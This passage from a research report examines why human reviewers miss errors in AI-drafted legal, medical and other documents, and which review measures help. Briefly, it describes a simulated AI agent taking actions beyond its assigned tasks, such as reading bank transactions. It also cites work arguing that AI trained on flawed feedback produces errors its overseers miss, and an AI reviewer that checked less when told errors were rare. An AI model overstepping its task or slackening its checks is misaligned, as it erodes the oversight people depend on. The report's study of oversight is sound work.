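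The missing figures also make it hard to compare lawyers with people who represent themselves. *Pro Se Automation*, the study behind the federal estimate, reports that people without lawyers filed 16.8% of non-prisoner federal civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year, up from a long-run level of about 11%. They account for most of the cases in Charlotin's worldwide database, so they seem overrepresented. They may check less carefully, but they may also use AI more often or use weaker tools. Lee similarly warns that the British percentages describe his collection, not the error rates of different groups.

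Surveys can fill part of the gap. Hicks cites a summer 2026 survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working temporarily at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. That figure shows how common the tools have become, but not how many students or supervisors check the output. A survey about checking would also depend on honest answers, and lawyers who said they had filed unchecked citations would be admitting to a breach of duty.

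Lawyers don't always admit to a judge that AI caused their errors. Brinsa describes a US government lawyer who blamed invented quotations on a draft filed by mistake and did not tell the court that they came from an AI platform. The Justice Department's misconduct office concluded that the lawyer had knowingly violated the duty of candour. According to the ABA Journal, two lawyers in Puerto Rico submitted at least 55 defective citations and denied that AI had caused them. The judge didn't believe them, but a less suspicious judge might have blamed fewer errors on ordinary carelessness.

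The records probably also overrepresent invented cases relative to misread ones, because a database search exposes an invented case but not a misread one. Both kinds of error appeared in a submission to the European Court of Human Rights, which banned a Romanian lawyer from representing applicants before it for two years. *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* (So, 2026) reports that the submission cited cases that did not exist and real ones that contradicted its argument. The court said that a "cursory check" of its case law database could have revealed many of the errors, but it still had to spend considerable time verifying the submission.

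If newer AI models invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, the number of reported incidents could keep falling while a larger share of the remaining errors goes unnoticed. The Kansas brief suggests how large that share might be, since a check only for invented cases would have missed ten of its eleven listed problems.

Other regulated content gets less hostile scrutiny than a court filing. Nobody is paid to look for errors in an AI-drafted reply to a patient, and a regulator who reads a safety summary may not recheck every figure against the trial tables. A low number of publicly known errors in such documents would therefore not be evidence that doctors and medical writers catch more errors than lawyers do.

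## Why do qualified reviewers miss errors?

Qualified reviewers miss errors for several reasons, and lack of expertise is often not the main one. The local lawyer in the Kansas case, for example, knew how to check a citation but didn't check any. Some reviewers look less closely because the AI is usually right. Others look closely but don't have the information needed to spot the mistake, and some notice a problem but don't act on it. Most of the evidence on these causes comes from people who judged images, monitored machines or chose between answers, so applying it to documents takes some inference.

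Reviewers also miss errors in ordinary work, so AI drafting can't be the whole explanation. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers ran an AI checker on 60 published papers from the field of AI. People examined the 316 possible mistakes it flagged and confirmed 263, more than four per paper, of which they considered 86 substantive. The papers' authors and any pre-publication reviewers had missed these mistakes.

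### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring means that the first answer people see pulls their own judgment towards it. Anchoring overlaps with automation bias, but a colleague's figure can anchor someone just as a machine's can. In the invented trial, the wrong figure of 206 patients could anchor the medical writer.

The evidence on single recommendations comes from AI-assisted professional work, including the heart-sound and mammogram experiments described earlier. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a similar result from criminal justice. In 2019, Green and Chen gave people pretrial case files, some with an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities, because participants anchored on the number.

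*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. If this also applies to documents, reviewers will be least independent where their judgment matters most. A writer can confirm a count of serious events in a minute, but deciding whether a drug was "well tolerated" takes much longer.

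### Fading vigilance and rare errors

People become less vigilant when they do monotonous work for a long time, so a reviewer may be tired by page 180 of a study report. People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when they are rested. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in the last 20 reports may have stopped expecting to find errors.

Much of the research on vigilance, summarised in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, concerns people who monitor automated systems. Both experts and novices tend to check highly reliable systems too rarely. In one experiment, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand.

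*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports a field experiment in which people labelling data for AI systems missed a larger share of targets as the targets became rarer. In one condition, where 10% of items were targets, they missed more than half of them. Pooling several people's judgments usually reduced the misses, but not in that condition, because most of the people were wrong. Material errors should be much rarer than 10% in a good drafting tool's output. However, the labellers judged each item quickly, while a medical writer can trace every number to a table, and a full trace doesn't depend on expecting an error.

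### How a more accurate AI can make errors harder to catch

If people miss more errors when errors are rare, a better AI tool will lower the share of errors that reviewers catch. In the example from the start of the report, six of the tool's 20 faulty summaries got past the reviewer. Suppose a better tool produces eight faulty summaries, but the reviewer has relaxed and catches two. Six still go out, so the company's summaries are no more accurate than before.

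Reviewers can miss errors without being tired or careless. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes theoretical work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon showing that motivating people to check an AI costs more as its errors become rarer. Someone who expects to find nothing has little reason to look carefully. In practice, a lawyer or doctor who could lose a licence also has reasons beyond pay to check.

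*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a similar calculation on an AI reviewer, which checked AI-drafted briefs against company accounts. The instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. With those values, checking every line was worthwhile only if the stated error rate was above 4.5%. The AI reviewer checked more when the researchers told it that errors were more common, though not exactly in the pattern they had predicted. The result isn't direct evidence about people, but it suggests that checking can fall as drafts improve even without boredom.

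The remaining errors may also be subtler. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had altered some of the ratings. The experts caught 55% of the planted errors when the rating was off by four points, 41% when it was off by three and 29% when it was off by two. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which is about AI systems that do research, argues that an AI trained on human feedback with blind spots will tend to make errors that later reviewers also overlook. A drug company that improves its drafting tool using writers' corrections could have this problem, because a liver finding that every writer missed would not appear among the corrections.

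### The recruiting experiment

The best-known direct test is a hiring experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, in which Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. The recruiters had to select people with strong mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so the applicants' true scores were known. Some recruiters worked alone. Others had an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or almost 100% of the time, and they knew which kind they had.

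The experiment tested a model in which people check the AI's output only if they doubt it enough to justify the effort. Suppose a reviewer thinks checking is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above 5%, and always finds the error after checking. If the tool is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer checks everything and no errors remain. If it is wrong 4% of the time, the reviewer checks nothing and 4% of the outputs are wrong. A perfect tool also leaves no errors. The final error rate therefore rises and then falls as the AI improves.

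Recruiters without AI spent an average of 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds longer, while those with the 85% AI took about as long as those without AI. Recruiters with the better AI followed its recommendations about 74% of the time, compared with 53% for the weaker AI. The difference in time was larger among experienced recruiters, who also accounted for most of the weaker AI's benefit to accuracy. So the better AI reduced effort compared with the weaker AI, but not significantly compared with having no AI.

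The effect on decisions was much less clear. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. The difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant. On a second measure, which gave more credit for confident right answers, the difference was at the edge of significance. Recruiters opened about the same number of sections in each application with either AI.

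Collins doubts that the result would replicate. The instructions described the better AI in warmer words as well as with a higher number, so the wording may have caused the difference. Collins also points out that the better AI was right 85% of the time alone, so recruiters made its results worse by overruling it. For a firm that only wanted accurate selections, they intervened too much. Intervening less is harder to recommend for a study report, where someone has to sign and a single missed safety finding can matter more than many correct figures.

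The experiment also provides a small test of whether vigilance fades. Recruiters worked faster in the second half of the main task but were no less accurate. The whole job took about an hour, though, which is short compared with reviewing a study report.

A laboratory experiment also had mixed results. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, the automation's reliability made no significant difference overall to how often people correctly rejected its advice. But when the display explained the advice more fully, people were less likely to reject wrong advice from the more reliable system. The direct tests therefore provide clearer evidence that people put in less effort with a better AI than that they make more mistakes.

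### Fluent prose, missing facts and too little time

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a paper on AI in policing, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that prose is harder to question than a score. A number from a risk tool is obviously something to evaluate, while an AI-written summary reads like a note from a colleague. A colleague's bad argument warns the reader that the conclusion may be wrong, but a language model can argue well for a wrong conclusion, so the reader may not get that warning.

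The main evidence cited for the idea that fluency hides errors is a study of 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people, in which training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The study measured how far AI text persuades people, not whether professionals find errors in it. It also doesn't show that a well-written safety summary is less accurate than a clumsy one. The idea fits what medical writers report, but it still needs a test in which reviewers see the same error in polished and rough drafts.

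Relins and Birks point out that an AI can leave out or overemphasise evidence while every sentence remains true. The sentence about average liver-enzyme levels in the invented trial, for example, is true but misleading. Omissions are hard to find because the text contains no false statement to notice, but the catch rates from clinical work are mixed, as the patient portal study and *CARE* showed.

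Time pressure makes all of this worse, according to two papers that rely on argument and calculation. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that AI produces so much work that people have to review it quickly. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half. The residents in Small and colleagues' study also worked under a tight time limit, but no group had more time, so the study can't show how many errors the limit caused.

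### Is human review of general-purpose AI incoherent?

Relins and Birks also raise a more basic objection. With a narrow tool, such as one that estimates the risk of reoffending, the person and the machine do different jobs. The tool produces a score with a known error rate, and the officer decides what the score means using facts the tool doesn't have, without needing to repeat the calculation.

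A general-purpose AI does analysis that a police officer would otherwise do. If it summarises a set of witness statements, the officer can find a mistake only by already knowing the right summary, in which case the AI wasn't needed, or by reading the statements, which is the work the AI was supposed to save. Relins and Birks conclude that it is "incoherent" to expect both the full time savings and meaningful human review, and they recommend pausing the operational use of such AI in policing.

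*Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) supports part of this argument. In its experiment, an AI described what was happening in a video game and judged whether it showed a defect. When the description was right but the judgment was wrong, testers with the AI were correct 51.7% of the time, compared with 37.0% for testers without it. When both were wrong, the figures were 9.8% and 30.6%. Testers with the AI could often reject its wrong judgment when its description was accurate, but rarely when the description was also wrong.

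The argument is weaker where a reviewer can check each claim against a source. A medical writer only has to open one table to discover that 206 is the wrong number of patients, and a lawyer needs only one search to discover that a cited case doesn't exist. In *Counting the Bandages*, every figure in a brief could be looked up in the company's accounts. Checking a claim this way takes far less work than producing the document, so the AI can save time even if someone verifies every figure.

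The objection is stronger for omissions and emphasis, because catching these requires the writer to go through the tables with their own idea of what matters. Even so, going through a fixed set of tables may take less time than writing the report. Merck's reported time savings, which account for human review, suggest that a company can review the work and still save time, though they don't show how many errors get through.

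Reviewers can also contribute without repeating the analysis. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which AI agents did most of the work and a person supervised. The person detected only 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by the main group of agents. The agents often found problems in code and logs, but the person could see when a result made no physical sense. Similarly, a senior physician who reads that a drug lowered every patient's blood pressure by the same amount will suspect an error before checking the data.

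Relins and Birks describe a trade-off between saving time and checking properly. It is mild for citations and figures but severe for a summary of long interviews, where a reviewer has to read most of the original to judge fairly what the AI left out. "Incoherent" is therefore too strong a word to describe all document review.

### Loss of skill

Reviewers learn what a good document contains partly by writing documents themselves. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that AI now does the work that keeps people competent to oversee it. Liu and colleagues distinguish "deskilling", in which experienced people lose an ability, from "never-skilling", in which trainees don't develop it. For example, a medical writer who hasn't drafted a safety section for five years might become slower to see which liver results matter, and a new writer who has only edited AI drafts might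 never learn to recognize them.

The strongest evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced an AI to point out growths, then used it on some days and not others. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones. The 19 doctors had 28 years of experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

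The study was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested the heavier workload could explain the drop in detection. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Detection fell most at the centres that started with the highest rates, which would also happen if those rates had been unusually high by chance.

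Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies when they used AI, compared with 28.4% before AI was introduced. The drop was not statistically significant after adjustment for differences between patients and doctors. But if detection also fell when doctors used AI, loss of unaided skill is unlikely to be the only cause.

A newer study found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used an AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The seven less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% after it was removed, not significantly different from their starting rate. This trial was also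 small and not randomised, and some of the less experienced doctors did few colonoscopies after the AI was removed.

The doctors in the Norwegian study had stopped using the AI, while those in the Polish study still had it on other days and may have come to expect its help. A medical writer who has AI drafts for only some sections is more like the Polish doctors.

AI may even help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better later, though the study included only six doctors. Sánchez searched for direct evidence that AI makes clinicians lose skill and found only the Polish study. All of this research measures how well doctors find growths in the bowel, so it provides little evidence about whether medical writers or lawyers lose the ability to spot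 errors in a draft.

### Attention, knowledge, information and authority

These causes lead to four kinds of failure, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Failure | Example with the safety summary | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | The writer has the right table and knows how to use it, but doesn't open it | Time, workload or the review procedure |
| Knowledge | The writer sees five patients with raised liver enzymes and doesn't realise that this matters | Training, practice or a different reviewer |
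| Information | The writer never receives the table of abnormal results | Access to the sources |
| Authority | The writer notices the missing finding but can't delay the submission | Power to stop the document, and support for using it |

Authority's influence on reviewers is easy to overlook because they appear to have approved the text freely. Allan Tucker, another expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, suggested that people may agree with an AI because they would have to defend overruling it if they turned out to be wrong. Krieger (2026), in *Clinical cognition in the age of cardiovascular AI*, describes a related problem, "responsibility drift", in which everyone assumes that someone else has checked the output. The Kansas brief, which five lawyers signed, is an example.

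Knowing that a reviewer missed an error isn't enough to tell why. Most physicians in the patient portal study missed the child's diabetic emergency, perhaps because they skimmed the message or didn't recognise the symptoms. An organisation could find out by showing reviewers the passage again and asking whether anything is wrong with it. If they see the problem at once, they probably weren't paying enough attention the first time. If they see it only after receiving the source, they lacked information, and if they don't see it even then, they lack knowledge. A reviewer who noticed the error at the time and let it through may admit this only if it is safe to do so.

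## Which changes to review help people catch more errors?

Warnings that point reviewers to doubtful AI output have the strongest evidence. They improved physicians' reasoning in a randomised trial and helped readers find the right facts in a laboratory experiment. Studies of the many other remedies often measure trust, speed or satisfaction, but a reviewer can become warier of a draft without correcting more errors.

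### Links from claims to sources

A link saves time only if it takes the reviewer close to the evidence. *MAPLE* (2026), a test of AI summaries of medical research, distinguishes between tracing a claim to a source and quickly locating the words that support it. A link to a 40-page appendix identifies the source but leaves the reviewer to search for the words. The AI models in the test were better at tracing claims than at making the supporting words quick to locate. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) evaluates a stricter method, in which the AI supplies a word-for-word quotation for each clinical claim. Simple software can confirm that the quotation is in the source, but someone still has to judge whether it supports the claim.

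*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), the most relevant test among professionals, studied 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Its software splits an AI answer and its source papers into separate claims and matches them. It shows which claims in the answer lack support and which claims from the papers are missing from the answer. In the invented trial, a tool like this could show that the draft omits the five patients with raised liver enzymes, which an ordinary link can't do.

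Each participant edited one AI text with this new software and another with ordinary source citations. Participants trusted the AI less on average with the software (3.7 compared with 4.2 on a seven-point scale), but they edited the text about as much either way. More than half mentioned the time limit of about 20 minutes per task, and one said they had depended on the AI more because of it.

The experiment shows that people can trust a draft less and still leave it largely as it is. It doesn't show that detailed links fail, because the researchers measured how many words people changed, not how many errors remained. They also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, some because the software had been too slow for them to use properly.

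An AI summary with source references made little measurable difference in a hospital test either. Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, asked eight physicians 19 questions about each patient's history of heart failure. For half the patients, the physicians also had an AI summary that listed its source notes. With the summary, they took 9.5 minutes per patient and answered 87% of the questions correctly. Without it, they took 10.3 minutes and answered 88% correctly. Neither difference was statistically significant. The physicians valued the references but disliked scrolling to the bottom of the page to find them. Because nobody used a summary without references, the study can't show what effect the references themselves had.

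### Marks on doubtful passages

Software can also mark the passages most likely to be wrong. *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12 people, who used AI answers to complete quizzes about a fictional company's documents. They could open the documents at any time. Many of the answers contained a planted error that either contradicted the documents or wasn't supported by them.

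| What participants saw | Correct quiz answers |
|---|---|
| No marks | 78.1% |
| One colour for all doubtful sentences | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for contradictions and unsupported statements | 87.5% |
| Separate colours and a written explanation | 86.9% |

The clear improvement came from going from no marks to one colour, and the differences between the three marked versions could be due to chance. People took about 11% longer with two colours than with one. Participants ranked the version with explanations most useful, although it didn't measurably improve their answers. They also seemed to open the documents less often with explanations, about nine times per 20 tasks compared with 12 for the two colours alone.

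Wrong marks can also mislead people. In a follow-up test, the researchers deliberately put wrong marks in half of the tasks. Participants answered 79% of the questions correctly in those tasks and 90% in the others. The two sets contained different questions, so the marks may not explain the whole gap.

The software that chose the marks flagged all 104 sentences with planted errors and only 19 of 501 correct sentences. Real documents should contain far fewer errors, though, so false alarms would make up more of the marks. In a study report with 1,000 sentences, five of them wrong, software with the same error rates would flag all five and about 38 correct ones. A medical writer could check those 43 sentences fairly quickly, but might start to dismiss the marks after finding nothing wrong with the first 20.

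The best evidence from professionals concerns diagnosis. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 72 physicians trained in AI into two groups. The physicians assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious errors that the researchers had planted. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a traffic light with an accuracy rating for each recommendation. The ratings were averaged across three AI models from different families.

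Blinded assessors scored the physicians given warnings 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those without (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small. The score includes cases with good recommendations, so it doesn't measure how many errors physicians caught. This was a randomised test of a practical warning, using professionals and known errors, and few other remedies have been tested this way.

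### Explanations

The largest experiment on explanations found a striking gain in accuracy, but less evidence that radiologists caught more errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a medical journal's image quiz (2,020 diagnoses in total). They saw a short description and at least one CT or MRI image for each case, and typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

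The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or to see one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an older model.

| Group | Radiologists | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | – | – | – |
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
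| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 30 | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the AI's explanation was also wrong. For the group with five diagnoses, the column counts only the AI's first choice.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists identify and correct the AI's errors. Radiologists did this better with step-by-step reasoning than with the list of five diagnoses, which may have made them less likely to think of anything that wasn't on it. But they rejected about 70% of wrong answers whether the AI gave step-by-step reasoning or a single diagnosis with little explanation.

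Step-by-step reasoning may have done better than the single diagnosis partly because the AI was more accurate in that format and radiologists followed its correct answers more readily. The researchers adjusted for the AI's accuracy and still found a benefit. But when they looked only at cases where the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this excludes the cases where the format mattered most. The AI was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, so the rejection rates are based on very few errors.

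Other research is less favourable to explanations. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, found that written reasoning made people more likely to follow wrong AI suggestions, while highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect. Liu and colleagues also report that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier work in which explanations raised trust in both right and wrong answers, while sources helped people tell them apart.

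An explanation is probably most useful when it gives the reviewer something to check. In the invented trial, a note that the percentages cover "all 206 patients assigned to the drug" would point the writer to the mistake. A note that the result "fits the drug's known safety profile" might reassure the writer but would give them nothing to look up.

### Automated checks

Simple software can look up every reference in a database and report those that don't exist. *SemanticCite* (2025) explains that such software can't tell whether a real source supports the claim it's cited for.

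Number checks have a similar limit. Software that searches the trial tables for "206" will find it and pass the sentence. If the company specifies that safety percentages must use the table of treated patients, the software can apply that rule to every percentage in the report. Someone has to know the rule first, but the check then doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

AI checkers can look for a wider range of errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, because they often missed different errors. The seven errors that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

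Litvak didn't count false alarms, so the pooled result may be less useful than it looks. If six systems each raise 20 unfounded objections to a report, someone has to deal with up to 120. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists who assessed AI reviews of research papers described an AI that misquoted an author and then criticised the author for the misquotation. Another disputed a figure, apparently without checking the supplementary material. Peer reviewers in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) thought AI could reduce the work of checking citations but, for this reason, were unsure how far to rely on its judgments.

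The drafting tool and the checker may also share mistakes. A model that misreads a table footnote while drafting may misread it again while checking. A checker given the same incomplete set of tables can't find what is missing, whichever model it uses. In Kamei's experiment, GPT-5 both wrote the texts and flagged every planted error, but a model may find a deliberate error much more easily than its own misreading.

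Using models from different families, as Qazi and colleagues did, should reduce this problem, but the seven omissions that every system missed in Litvak's test suggest it won't eliminate it. Suppose an AI checker catches 71 of 100 errors and a medical writer would normally catch 60%. If the writer also catches 60% of the remaining 29, about 12 will be left. If those 29 are mostly omissions that the writer tends to miss too, the number left could be closer to 29.

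### Second reviewers and planted errors

A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers miss different errors. Two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors will together catch 84% if their misses are unrelated, but only 60% if they always miss the same ones. In the Strasbourg mammogram study, second readers corrected slightly less than half of the errors in the first readings.

In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026), two staff members at a research centre checked AI-drafted summaries of ten scholars' work without seeing each other's ratings. They opened the source of each finding before accepting, editing or rejecting the finding, and gave a reason for each rejection, such as "wrong person" or "unsupported by source". The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the second reviewer added.

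A company can also use independent records to estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The second reviewer caught 12 of the first reviewer's 20, or 60%. If they also caught 60% of all the errors, the 15 they found imply a total of 25. The two reviewers found 23 different errors between them, so about two remain. The true number will be higher if both tend to overlook the same kinds of error.

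Planting known errors gives a more direct measurement. In *EduPanel*, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors overall and objected to 10% of the correct AI outputs. A company needs both figures, because a reviewer who objected to everything would catch every planted error.

Planting errors might also improve reviewers' work. Errors would be less rare, and reviewers would learn what they had missed, which otherwise seldom happens. But researchers have used planted errors mainly to measure reviewers' performance, not to test whether it improves. With regulated content, a planted error could also end up in a real submission. A company could avoid this by planting errors in copies of old reports.

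### Training

People with general training in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, found that trained physicians were vulnerable to wrong recommendations. Everyone in the trial was trained, so the trial can't show whether the training helped.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* reports a similar result among 185 medical students who had attended a lecture on AI's limits. AI made 65 of them more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups reported being more influenced by the AI than the remaining students did, so they noticed its influence but apparently couldn't tell whether it was helping.

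Training in a specific skill looks more promising. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that training made professional analysts better at distinguishing real images from AI-generated ones. It also describes an earlier comparison of five kinds of training, in which pointing out the typical flaws in AI images worked best. The equivalent for medical writers would be to show them past drafts in which the tool used the wrong patient group or left out a laboratory finding. But image training often makes people more suspicious of real images too, so trained writers might likewise spend more time questioning correct figures.

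Training can also help people follow procedure without any evidence that it helps them catch more errors. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* found that Romanian hospital nurses who knew more about AI law were much more likely to follow the rules for using a warning system. The study didn't measure how many of the system's errors the nurses caught, and a one-time survey can't show whether the knowledge changed their behaviour.

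### Workload and interface design

Limiting how many documents each person reviews would give them more time for each one. The case for this is strong, but it depends mostly on reasoning and on accounts of time pressure, such as those from the NASA researchers. A proper test would give similar reviewers different workloads and count the errors they missed.

Companies can at least measure how long a proper check takes. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, experts needed 15 to 60 minutes per review to evaluate and fact-check the AI answers in one of the two sets of reviews they examined. At that rate, one person could check the answers for eight to 32 reviews in an eight-hour day without breaks. Someone assigned 50 would have to check each one more quickly and probably less thoroughly.

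Editing AI drafts of short documents may save no time. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned physicians at a Japanese hospital to edit AI drafts or write without AI, and 17 completed the trial. Those who edited drafts finished discharge summaries about a minute sooner but took almost a minute longer over referral letters, which took only about three minutes to write without AI. Neither difference was statistically significant. The edited drafts were better than the documents written without AI on most measures of quality, and the unedited AI drafts were the worst. A hospital that limited review to a few seconds per document could lose the gain in quality from editing.

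A better interface can make reviewing more pleasant, though not necessarily more accurate. In the study of university tutors published in October 2026, Faas and colleagues made six changes after about two months. The tutors could now:

- filter the conversations they reviewed;
- save conversations for later;
- receive comments on their feedback;
- share examples with other tutors;
- send messages to students;
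- see the AI behave differently after the researchers revised its instructions using the tutors' feedback.

The tutors particularly liked the filter and the page for sharing examples, but they still found the work repetitive and weren't sure whether their feedback mattered. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can't fix that doubt if the organisation doesn't act on reviewers' feedback or show them the result. The study didn't count errors, and eight tutors are too few for firm conclusions about their ratings. The filter might even be a risk for regulated content, because reviewers who choose the most interesting documents could leave errors in the dull ones.

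Cognitive forcing, another interface change, didn't help in the heart-sound experiment. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found few significant differences in overreliance between the methods it tested.

### From noticing an error to correcting it

Most of these remedies help people notice a problem, but a reviewer must also recognise that it is serious and be able to act on it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into four steps: monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. This framework came out of a 2025 seminar of researchers in computing, psychology, law and other fields. The table applies it to the missing liver findings in the invented safety summary.

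| Step | What the medical writer does | What could go wrong | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Compares the draft with the tables and sees that it omits five patients with raised liver enzymes | The writer doesn't have the table or doesn't open it | Source links, marks and automated checks |
| Assess risk | Judges that the omission could change a regulator's view of the drug | The writer treats it as a minor matter of style | Specific training and advice from the study physician |
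| Decide | Chooses to correct the report and delay it for medical review | Two reviewers each expect the other to raise the problem | A rule for when to delay, and one named person who decides |
| Intervene | Restores the finding and holds the report until the medical officer has seen it | The writer has no authority or time to hold it | Authority to stop the submission, and a manageable workload |

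The framework also distinguishes between correcting one output in real time, looking for patterns across many outputs, and enforcing legal or contractual duties. Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, it exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. The template can help organisations find such weak points before an error occurs, but the researchers didn't test whether organisations that used it caught more errors.

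### Ranking by strength of evidence

The ranking below reflects the strength of the evidence that each measure helps people catch more errors, not how valuable the measure is likely to be. Workload limits are near the bottom because researchers have hardly tested them. Some checks are also justified without experimental evidence, such as a law firm looking up every citation.

| Rank | Measure | Best evidence | Effect on errors caught | Cost in time |
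|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marks and warnings | Randomised trial with 72 physicians, and an experiment with 12 readers | Probably more, if the marks are accurate | Two colours took about 11% longer than one |
| 2 | Second independent reviewer | Second readers of mammograms corrected almost half of first-reading errors | Probably more, but little evidence for documents | Up to twice the review time |
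| 3 | Automated checks | The best AI system found 71 of 100 planted errors | Probably more wrong facts, fewer gains on omissions | Time spent on false alarms |
| 4 | Explanations | Randomised experiment with 101 radiologists | Better diagnoses, but no clear gain in rejecting wrong ones | More to read |
| 5 | Links to sources | Tests with 26 researchers and eight physicians | More caution, but no measured gain in corrections | No significant change in the physicians' time |
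| 6 | Training | Trials and surveys of clinicians, students and analysts | Mixed, with better results for specific skills | Hours away from other work |
| 7 | Planted test errors | Studies that used them to measure reviewers | Unknown | Preparing and removing the errors |
| 8 | Workload limits | Review times and reports of time pressure | Unknown, but probably more | More staff hours |
| 9 | More engaging interfaces | Three-month study of eight tutors | Unknown | Little, once someone has built them |

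## Does human-in-command oversight let fewer errors through?

No published study appears to have compared the number of errors left in documents released under human-in-the-loop review with the number left under human-in-command oversight. Simple arithmetic shows that human-in-command oversight could let fewer errors through if managers withdraw the AI from the right tasks and reviewers keep checking the rest. It could also let more through, because the people in command may decide that nobody needs to read each draft.

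### The nearest experiment

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested setting rules in advance, which is one part of human-in-command oversight. In the United States, 113 people who worked outside the software industry supervised a simulated AI agent. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as reading the user's bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling, went beyond those tasks.

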